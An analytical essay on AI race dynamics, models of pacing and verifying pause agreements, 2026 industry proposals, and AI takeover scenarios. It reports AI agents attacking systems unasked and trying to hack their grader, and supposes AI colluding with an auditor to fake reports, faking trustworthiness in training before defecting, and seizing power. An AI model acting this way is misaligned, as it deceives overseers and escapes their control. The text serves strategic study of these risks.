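The firms may still race when the hazard is higher than this. If they are level and only one slows down, the other still goes above the threshold, so the careful firm faces the same danger and earns less. A firm that is ahead can remove the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. In the meantime it gives up half of its growth, (1 − g) × a, or 25 percent a year. If the hazard is below that rate, the best response to a rival that always races is to race too.

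The example therefore has three regions:

- **Hazard below 10 percent a year:** racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not, because either firm could earn more by racing.
- **Hazard from 10 to 25 percent:** racing and pacing are both equilibria, although both firms would prefer pacing.
- **Hazard above 25 percent:** pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In the second region, the threat of a race can hold the firms back. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh don't show that the firms must pace in the third region, because other patterns of behaviour might also be stable there.

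The second region is (1 − g) × b wide, so it grows with the harm that each firm's progress does to the other. If customers quickly switch to the best model, two firms could both want to slow down and still race.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 10 to 4 percent and the higher one from 25 to 10 percent. Faster safety progress made the competing labs in Gan's model race harder, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms also benefit from it when they pace, because they can go faster without crossing the threshold.

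### When one firm is ahead or safety is behind

Firms that are already above the threshold have to stop and wait for safety to catch up. The table shows how long two evenly matched firms would be willing to wait in the same example, if they discount the future at 25 percent a year. The last column shows how long each firm could hide its progress before joint pacing broke down. These figures follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

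| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria | Longest wait for safety | Longest period of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | Racing | None | None |
| 12% | Racing or pacing | 7 months | 11 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 15 months | 28 months |
| 20% | Racing or pacing | 24 months | 71 months |
| 30% | Pacing | 34 months | No limit |

If safety is further behind than the third column allows, both firms race, because waiting would cost them too much profit. Companies that put off pacing until their systems are far above the threshold may therefore no longer want to pace. The model only works in this example with a discount rate above 20 percent, far higher than the 3 percent Gan uses. More patient firms would generally wait longer.

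Under the pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up. The leader either keeps racing or stops to let the follower catch up. If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, the leader may go a little further before it stops.

A leader that stops gives up its lead because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the leader waits but the follower keeps racing, and the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed down. If the follower does slow down, their formulas imply that the leader earns about 7 percent more. The leader should therefore wait if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will slow down.

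The most profitable arrangement for the firms may not be the safest. In the main example, at a hazard of 15 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns going above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. A disaster in the model costs the firms only their own profits, so they have no reason to count the harm to everyone else.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

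A company can secretly race while appearing to pace itself. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about the model. A firm that races throughout the delay gains a lead that its rival can never close, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

At a hazard of 12 percent, joint pacing can last even if rivals take up to 11 months to detect a firm racing in secret. Just above the 10 percent cutoff, a few weeks of secrecy would be enough to end joint pacing. Above 25 percent, the detection delay doesn't matter, because a firm would rather keep pacing than risk a disaster by racing in secret.

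An outside evaluator would shorten this delay by working inside a company and reporting how capable its unreleased models are. The report would have to reach the company's rivals, or a regulator they trust. An evaluator who only checks that the company follows its own safety rules would not tell rivals whether the company was racing.

### How long an agreement can last

In Gan's model, two countries have an explicit agreement to pause, but each can still advance in secret. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

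If a country detects cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive when the chance of timely detection is at least 32 percent. At 32 percent, a cheater has a 32 percent chance of the racing payoff of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of the undetected cheating payoff of 3.2. The expected payoff is about 2.5, roughly the same as from holding back.

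Cheating has to be detected before the cheating country catches up, and the time available for this shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later makes faster progress, while the capability gap stays the same. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

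When inspectors have less time, they have to look harder to keep the same chance of detection. In Gan's main example, the time available falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
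| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, but the mechanism is more general. It means a treaty could weaken even if both sides obeyed it and neither gained an advantage.

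A 32 percent chance of detection might also be too low for a government worried about catastrophe, since most cheating would go undetected. By Gan's formula, raising the chance to 90 percent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That is more than three times as much as the countries are willing to pay for.

However, the follower may gain less from cheating than the payoffs suggest. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader then speeds up and still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. In that case, cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

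The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk from his takeoff model, the leader would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so the follower has nothing to fear from being caught. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is only 25 percent, the threat works immediately, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

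### Threatening to destroy a rival's data centres

A country that catches its rival cheating could attack the secret project instead of restarting its own. Fudenberg and Koh cite *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) as one outline of how the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centres might keep the United States and China cooperating.

Sabotage could help where the threat to restart fails. A leader that thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe has good reason not to join one, but it might still be willing to disable the only project that is racing.

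An attacker would still have to discover the project in time, locate it and be sure of the evidence. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, but real ones might, and bombing a data centre by mistake is much worse than restarting research by mistake. Katzke and Futerman count such attacks among the main dangers of a race because they could lead to a wider war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. If better algorithms eventually let a country train dangerous AI on a few scattered computers, there may be no large data centre to attack.

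### What companies have proposed and signed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had started to speed up its own development, and, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

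He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The two evenly matched firms in the example would wait about that long for safety at a hazard of 15 to 20 percent a year.

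Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

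Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed pacing, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

Holding back releases without slowing research would lengthen the period of secrecy that makes pacing harder. It also might not remove much danger, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, tried to hack the system that was grading them.

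Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion, because he also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and stop it from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

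In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But measures to slow that spread could also make China less willing to join the third step.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board oversee the results.

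None of these promises limits how fast a company can go. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The audits could make each company's work safer, but its rivals don't learn from them how far it has got. A company racing because it fears a rival's secret advance would have the same fear after the audits. The accord might still lead to something stronger, since its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

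That September, the White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if either is threatening sabotage. It can't show whether the other side is secretly training a stronger system.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace development and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without meaningful human control. Amodei still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

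A law like this would be easiest to pass and enforce in Fudenberg and Koh's second region, where both firms want to pace but each may fear that the other will race. If the hazard were lower, the firms would earn more by racing and have a reason to resist or evade the law. Support for the law from large companies is only weak evidence that they are in the second region because, as several critics of government intervention have warned, they might also hope it will protect them from new competitors.

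Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he criticised Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to raise standards across the industry, arguing that it encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence too and that Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate.

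### Slowing down at home while a rival races

Amodei says the three steps don't have to happen strictly in order. If American companies slow down together before China agrees to anything, the result depends heavily on the kind of limit they adopt. Gan tests several policies for a leader whose follower races at full speed.

| Leader's policy | Global risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No limit | 80% |
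| A ceiling on the monthly risk | 97% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models in their work | 87% |
| A quarter of computing power goes to safety, taken from customers | 57% |
| 5% goes to research and 25% to safety throughout | 41% |

The risk ceiling and the rule on older models both make the leader's own work safer but raise the global risk. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when its systems are already very dangerous. This gives the follower time to draw close, so the world faces two highly capable projects at once. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff works much better.

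A speed limit on recursive self-improvement might also take effect mainly near the end. Gan's result is therefore a reason for caution about adopting one without China, though it depends on his assumptions that the follower is less careful and learns a lot from the leader. The figures also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for joint restraint is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

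Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of these chips. The chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect, with monitoring technology that would take one or two years to develop.

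AI companies keep training new models under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They use these systems to work on alignment, inside data centres designed to keep the AI from escaping, until people are confident enough to go further.

This delay would make people wait longer for superintelligence, but they would still get many of the benefits of advanced AI. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, because AI would already have transformed the economy.

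Plan A rejects a permanent pause partly because agreements break down. The START and New START nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also use the missing 1.5 percent of chips for a secret project. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage, so a ten-year pause should be fairly safe, but a fifty-year pause would not be.

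Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI advances until development can continue without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe AI in the meantime. Because the halt has no fixed end date, it could last much longer than Plan A's pause and would depend even more on verification.

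Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than any agreement in Gan's main examples. But those agreements weaken because a secret project has more and more computing power to use. If inspectors kept the hidden stock of chips from growing, the time needed to catch up would shrink only slowly, as better algorithms got more out of the same chips.

Political objections may be harder to answer. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that the scenario assumes American leaders will accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028. The reader also asks why a government that believed this would not take over the companies developing the technology.

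Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that inspections don't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. This would help win Beijing's agreement but could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as an attempt to contain China.

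Helping China catch up would also make the agreement harder to maintain. If the two countries are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals can start only if a country needs a lead of at least 6.9 months to dominate the other. If the required lead is 12 months, the agreement ends in month 12.4, about six months sooner than when one country starts clearly ahead.

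## The main scenarios compared

If two countries are level in AI, each may need the other's agreement before slowing down. A country a year ahead could slow down alone, but how much that would achieve depends on takeoff speed and how many others are developing advanced systems.

The table below combines the three variables. A fast takeoff lasts about 18 months or less, and a slow one lasts three years or more. "Few" means two or three actors that each control their own speed, and "many" means five or more. A small lead is a few months at most, and a large lead is at least a year.

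The entries are judgments based on the models and arguments above. They assume that safety research works and that the risk at full speed is well above 5 percent, which is roughly the risk at which a year's delay breaks even using Gan's inputs. Three of the slow cases are marked "probably" because a slow takeoff may carry less risk.

| Case | Main danger | What a safety cost buys | Worth it for everyone? | Can the payer afford it? |
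|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, few actors, large lead | One system takes over, or its owners seize power | Testing before release, and limits on who commands the system | Yes | Yes, if the delay is shorter than the lead |
| Fast, few actors, small lead | A two-sided race, with a risk of sabotage or war | Little alone, a great deal if both pause | Yes | Only with an agreement |
| Fast, many actors, large lead | The leader's system fails, or a rival steals it | Testing before release, and better security | Yes | Yes, while its secrets hold |
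| Fast, many actors, small lead | A careless race | A small cut in the shared danger | Yes, under a common rule | No |
| Slow, few actors, large lead | Lasting concentration of power | Repeated testing, but little protection from the owners | Probably | Yes |
| Slow, few actors, small lead | A long arms race | Time to build trust and set up inspections | Probably | Partly, if the rival can verify the restraint |
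| Slow, many actors, large lead | Careless followers reach dangerous systems later | Safety methods that followers can copy | Probably | Yes, until newcomers catch up |
| Slow, many actors, small lead | Gradual loss of human influence | Safer systems, but little influence for people | Yes, under a common rule | Only if the cost is small |

These cases aren't equally likely. Large leads are rarer when there are many competitors, though a fast takeoff could quickly reduce them to one.

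If two or three countries continue to have similar AI capabilities, the greatest danger may be military. Each country might let AI run its drones, weapons factories and surveillance. Even if each system served its own country as intended, the systems could misjudge one another's strength, start an arms race and be drawn into war by their earlier commitments to fight. Tests of a single system might miss these flaws in judgment, because they matter only when rival systems interact.

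### One clear leader in a fast takeoff

In the catastrophe most readers remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI quickly becomes far better than people at everything, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. It may have the wrong goal because its developer chose a poor one, such as maximising production, or because training produced a goal that nobody chose. It starts with no factories or weapons, so it could take over only if it were extraordinarily capable, perhaps at hacking and persuasion.

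The developer would have no time to correct such a system after releasing it, so the safety work has to come first. A developer with a year's lead has time for that, even in a nine-month takeoff.

If takeoff is fast and only one lab is close to it, that lab's precautions also protect nearly everyone. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expects that with a fast enough takeoff, AI would go wrong inside a lab instead of across the whole world.

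A system that obeys its developer perfectly creates a different danger. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup today needs soldiers, police and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that those people can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would weaken both checks.

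Ordinary safety work could make a coup easier, because an AI that reliably follows orders is more useful to the plotters. Preventing a coup requires other precautions, such as dividing control of the system among several people, recording every instruction and letting outsiders check whose orders it follows. These would probably delay development much less than a year of alignment research. But they limit the power of the people who would have to adopt them, so the leader may not want them even if it can accept the delay.

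The two dangers may also be connected. One view in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* is that a human takeover is as likely to replace an AI takeover as a future with no takeover. If so, preventing a coup would sometimes just lead to an AI takeover instead. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. If the commenter is right, precautions against a coup also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

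*The polarity problem*, a draft paper, argues that a future with several superintelligences is likely to be safer than one with a single superintelligence, because people are less likely to lose all their power. This counts against deliberately creating a large lead so that the leader can take more precautions. If those precautions fail, no other actor could limit the damage.

### Near equals in a fast takeoff

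If five labs are only weeks apart, a lab that pauses for three months of safety work will probably spend the rest of the takeoff behind rivals that did less of it.

The world also gains little when one lab nearly stops its research on its own. In Gan's model, this reduces risk by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

The flash economy scenario shows that such a race could end badly even if the technical problems are fairly easy. Somebody publishes or leaks the breakthrough needed to build autonomous organisations run by AI, so no single group can control the technology. Within months these organisations spread widely, and their benefits are so large that governments hesitate to interfere. The AI systems agree to divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves to avoid fighting. They take over once they have built their own infrastructure.

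Fairly simple corrections might have fixed these systems, but nobody had the time or authority to correct them all. A common rule would therefore help a great deal, as long as it was ready before the takeoff began.

A careful lab can still make a difference before the race, without having to fall behind during it. It could develop safety methods that put their users at almost no disadvantage, or help governments prepare to verify a joint slowdown.

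### Near equals in a slow takeoff

With many competitors and several years of progress, there may never be a moment when AI visibly takes over. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He expects machine learning to make us much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, but to help less with goals that are harder to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase people's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

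A police force that relied on AI might reduce complaints by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, people could notice this and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to follow, and they would need AI to notice such problems and choose the measures too.

Andrew Critch tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software first advises managers and then replaces them, sometimes even the chief executive. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies can make deals faster with one another than with anyone else, and they gradually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

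These companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Governments ask for more detailed reports, but the companies are drawn to countries with looser rules, and those countries' economies boom. In the end, the production web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. They all end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave. Likewise, aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough.

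Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments and markets might stop serving people even if elections and property rights survive. Workers receive about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to look after people, in addition to the pressure of votes and boycotts.

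If AI does the work, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. People might stay rich for a long time while losing their say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

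A developer can't prevent people as a whole from losing influence just by making its own AI safer, because this could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that much of the risk management would have to come later, through controls on how society adopts AI and help for people who can no longer earn a living.

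The relevant safety cost is therefore what society gives up to keep people in charge. A company might require a person to approve every major decision, and a government might tax AI's profits to subsidise human work or forbid AI to own property. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more valuable the activity it prevents.

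Countries can bear this cost for longer than companies. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and restricts AI so tightly that it grows by 3 percent a year while everyone else grows by 10 percent (the figures are illustrative). After 20 years its output has risen by 80 percent, so its people may live well, but its share of world output has fallen to about 8 percent. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least power.

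If governments tax AI companies and distribute the money, people can still buy what they need. But people would then rely on the state's payments, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so a government that later wanted to ignore its citizens could do so more easily.

People disagree about whether the world would let this continue for years. Governments have treated nuclear weapons as too dangerous to use whenever they might offer a temporary advantage, and they might treat AI with similar caution. Climate change is a less encouraging comparison. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet countries still haven't solved the problem. A gradual loss of influence looks more like climate change, because the profits come early and the damage comes later and falls on everyone.

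*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment or political unrest could slow investment in AI, which might give people a chance to regain control, though the slowdown could also come too late.

The gradual stage may also be short. In the LessWrong discussion of *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that such stories lead readers to think no robot armies will seize control. Christiano agreed that a takeover by force would probably follow, perhaps a year after things went badly wrong. He had focused on the earlier stage because it contains the last chances to prevent the disaster. A country that restricted AI might therefore lose its independence long before 20 years of slower growth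 had reduced its share of the world economy.

### One clear leader in a slow takeoff

A leader with years to spare can test a system, fix its faults and test it again. It can also pause for a year early on and make up most of the lost time later.

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe a scenario with a good outcome. In it, advanced AI comes to need more computing power than private companies can afford, so governments take over the largest projects. One project gets far enough ahead to invest heavily in long-term safety. It offers other countries access to its best AI if they stop developing their own, and it agrees to compromise on its political goals.

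The leading country could make this offer before it finished building transformative AI. If everyone could see that it was going to win, other countries would have good reason to accept, and it could put economic pressure on the few that refused. But Hobbhahn and colleagues doubt that one country could easily get so far ahead, or that others could judge its lead accurately. They also point out that a country with such a lead might not use it well.

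Concentrated power is the main danger here, and the extra time can make it worse. A government that earned its income from AI and used AI to maintain order would depend less on its citizens each year. It could learn to predict protests and stop them before they began. By the end of a slow takeoff, people might have no practical way to remove the government that had promised to act on their behalf.

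A longer safety programme would not solve this, and could extend the period in which one government held all the most powerful systems. Independent courts, foreign inspectors or a binding promise to share control would address the problem more directly. A leading country would have the money and time for any of these, but it would have to give up some of its freedom to act while other countries and its own citizens still had enough power to hold it to the promise.

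The leader could also lose control of its AI after years of careful work. In one scenario based on Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoffs, a project keeps buying computing power, pulls far ahead of its rivals and finds too late that its tests missed a serious flaw. Whether the rivals' systems are safe then hardly matters, because none of them is strong enough to stop the leader's AI.

### Competitive pressure and technical failure

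Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin have compared seven stories about AI takeovers. They looked at which decisions people would have to get wrong, how strong competitive pressure would be, how capable AI would have to be to take over, and how well people could fix problems as they arose. According to their overview, *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, AI safety and governance researchers estimated in a survey that three of the seven stories account for half of the existential catastrophes AI might cause.

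Fast scenarios require an extremely capable AI, because it has to seize power from a weak starting point. In slow scenarios, people hand over much of that power themselves, so the AI doesn't need to be as capable. But people would also have to keep using dangerous systems for years, and the main explanation for why they would is competition.

The final column of the next table is a judgment about what a slowdown would achieve if nothing else changed.

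| Scenario | Speed | Role of competition | Do repairs work? | Would slowing down be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single AI takes over | Fast | May explain why someone builds it, but not how it takes over | No time to try | No |
| Flash economy | Fast | Discourages governments from interfering | Possibly, with enough time | Perhaps, if everyone slows down |
| AI pursues what people can measure | Slow | Keeps companies using AI | For a while | Only partly |
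| AI learns to fool its overseers | Slow | Keeps companies using AI despite small disasters | For a while, then they fail | No |
| Production web | Slow | Drives the whole process | For a while, but companies make little effort | Only if competition also eases |
| AI secretly seeks influence | Slow | Keeps companies using AI despite serious damage | Rarely | No |
| One project pulls far ahead | Slow | Drives the project to get ahead | Not well enough before it takes over | No |

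The production web and the flash economy depend most on competition. If companies could all slow down together, they would have time to correct their systems and little reason to remove people from decisions. If only one company slowed down or kept people in its decisions, almost nothing would change, because its rivals would carry on.

In other scenarios, the methods themselves fail. Suppose an AI running a factory colludes with an AI auditor to report excellent sales that never happened. The owners discover the fraud and improve their monitoring. But they are still training the AI to make results look good to people, and a more capable system could satisfy the owners more easily by controlling what their sensors and reports show than by doing honest work. Slower progress would delay that outcome but would not remove its cause.

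An AI that secretly wants influence is even harder to correct. Christiano points out that such an AI can gain influence by doing well in training, so training may not distinguish it from a system with the intended goals. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, they reward systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. The AI might behave well for years, then stop cooperating during a war or a major cyberattack, when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once.

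Time helps with these failures only if researchers use it to find a better way to train or inspect AI, because otherwise people live with risky systems for longer.

Problems of medium difficulty may be the most dangerous. People avoid disaster if they can correct every fault, and early accidents may frighten them into stopping if they can't correct any. But if repairs work on weaker systems and fail on stronger ones, each successful repair encourages people to give AI more responsibility. Christiano adds that a society good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized warning. Spending on quick repairs could therefore reduce accidents for years while making the final failure more likely.

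### Where one actor's payment achieves most

A fast takeoff with one clear leader is among the most dangerous cases, but also among those that take the least sacrifice to improve. The leader controls most of the risk and can be far enough ahead to spend a year on testing without being overtaken. Limiting who can command its AI would require even less sacrifice. But if its testing methods are fundamentally inadequate, the leader would need a research breakthrough as well as extra time.

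A fast race between labs with similar capabilities could be just as deadly, and no lab can reduce the danger much by slowing down alone. Money spent earlier on verification and a common rule would achieve far more than the same amount spent on one lab pausing alone.

One company also has little effect on a gradual loss of human influence. If it keeps people in charge of its decisions, it may lose customers to more automated companies, and the rest of the economy will change anyway. A large country can protect its own institutions for some time, but it needs other countries to adopt similar limits before its relative power declines too far.

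A clear leader in a slow takeoff can do technical safety work with little risk of losing its lead. Persuading it to accept limits on its own power is harder, and the difficulty grows the longer the attempt is delayed.

One actor's spending on safety would achieve more if a catastrophe didn't spread across borders. Shulman imagines a world in which AI systems take over the United States and China, but Japan's AI and robot army remain under human control. Japan's earlier safety spending would then have saved Japan, though not the other two countries. This can't happen in Gan's model, because one catastrophe ruins everyone.

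Shulman thinks such a patchwork would require a close balance of power, and generally expects people to either recover almost all control or lose almost all of it. In the same discussion, the researcher Wei Dai described one way the balance could break down. AI-run companies might merge easily because they don't have people's coordination problems. Some countries would forbid these mergers for safety reasons, while others would let a single AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage. That AI could eventually become powerful enough to defeat everyone else, including the countries that had given up this advantage for safety.

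## How strategists divide effort among scenarios

A fast race between evenly matched labs is among the most dangerous cases, but a researcher with a year to spare may do more good by preparing for a milder one. The value of that year depends on how likely the scenario is, how bad a catastrophe in it would be, and how much the extra work would lower the chance of one:

value of extra effort = probability of the scenario × harm × reduction in the chance of catastrophe

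Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance of a reckless race that could end in extinction, and a 30 percent chance of a slow takeoff that could leave people alive but permanently without influence. In this example, the harm from extinction is 100 and the harm from losing influence is 50. A year's work helps less in the race because developers have little time to use new research.

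| Scenario | Probability | Harm | Reduction from a year's work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless race | 5% | 100 | 1 percentage point | 0.05 |
| Slow takeoff | 30% | 50 | 2 percentage points | 0.30 |

The year is worth six times as much in the slow takeoff, even though the bad outcome there, losing influence, is rated only half as bad as extinction. The ranking would reverse only for someone who thought losing influence was less than about 8 percent as bad as extinction.

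Some people should still prepare for the race, because the easiest work on each scenario gets done first. If the tenth researcher on a scenario adds a tenth as much as the first, a group of 70 would do best to put 60 people on the slow takeoff and 10 on the race, since one more person would then be equally useful on either.

People can also try to make a better scenario more likely, for example by preparing a treaty. The gain is the probability they shift from a worse scenario to the better one, multiplied by the difference in risk between the two. Much of the disagreement among strategists is about whether to do this or to make the most likely scenarios safer.

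### Five levels of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts scenarios by how willing people are to act. Most of the plans end in a handoff, in which people let AI systems take over developing their successors and keeping them safe.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Resources for safety | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep the takeoff slow |
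| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand off quickly and perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside the company | Limited computing power | Get useful research out of the AI and prepare a handoff that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. If people could move ten percentage points of probability from E to A, the overall risk would fall by 6.8 points. Plan A is four steps up from E, so moving ten points up by a single plan would reduce the risk by 1.7 points on average. Some steps may reduce it much more than others.

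The overall risk is the average of the risks under each plan, weighted by how likely each plan is. If all five plans were equally likely and their risks were evenly spaced from 7 to 75 percent, the overall risk would be 41 percent. Those two assumptions only illustrate the method and are not Greenblatt's estimates.

Today's leads would make some of these plans hard to carry out. A model typically stays at the top of the Epoch index for seven weeks, slightly less than the shortest lead in Plan C, and the average American lead over China is well short of the year that Plan B requires. The government would therefore have to lengthen the national lead before it could spend that much time on safety.

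Greenblatt thinks people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and the weighting rule helps explain why. Under Plan A, extra safety work could reduce risk by at most 7 points, and governments would already be funding much of it. Under Plan E, the risk is enormous, but hardly anyone at the company would use the results. Under Plans C and D, someone is ready to act but lacks time or computing power. Greenblatt therefore considers AI companies' staff and leaders especially important, because they decide whether to use a lead for safety work.

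This choice also affects which safety methods are worth developing. A method that takes a year to apply is useful under Plans A and B but too slow for Plan C. A small team under Plan D might persuade its company to adopt a filter that adds 1 percent to computing costs, but probably not one that doubles them. Researchers who expect C or D therefore have more reason to reduce the time and computing that safety methods require than to make those methods as thorough as possible.

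### Improving a bad plan or reaching a better one

The case for working on Plan A instead rests on how much lower the risk is under Plan A than under Plan E. Each percentage point of probability that moves from E to A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points. If Plans C and D are together 60 percent likely, research that cuts the risk under both by one point lowers the overall risk by 0.6 points, slightly less than a campaign that moves one point of probability from E to A.

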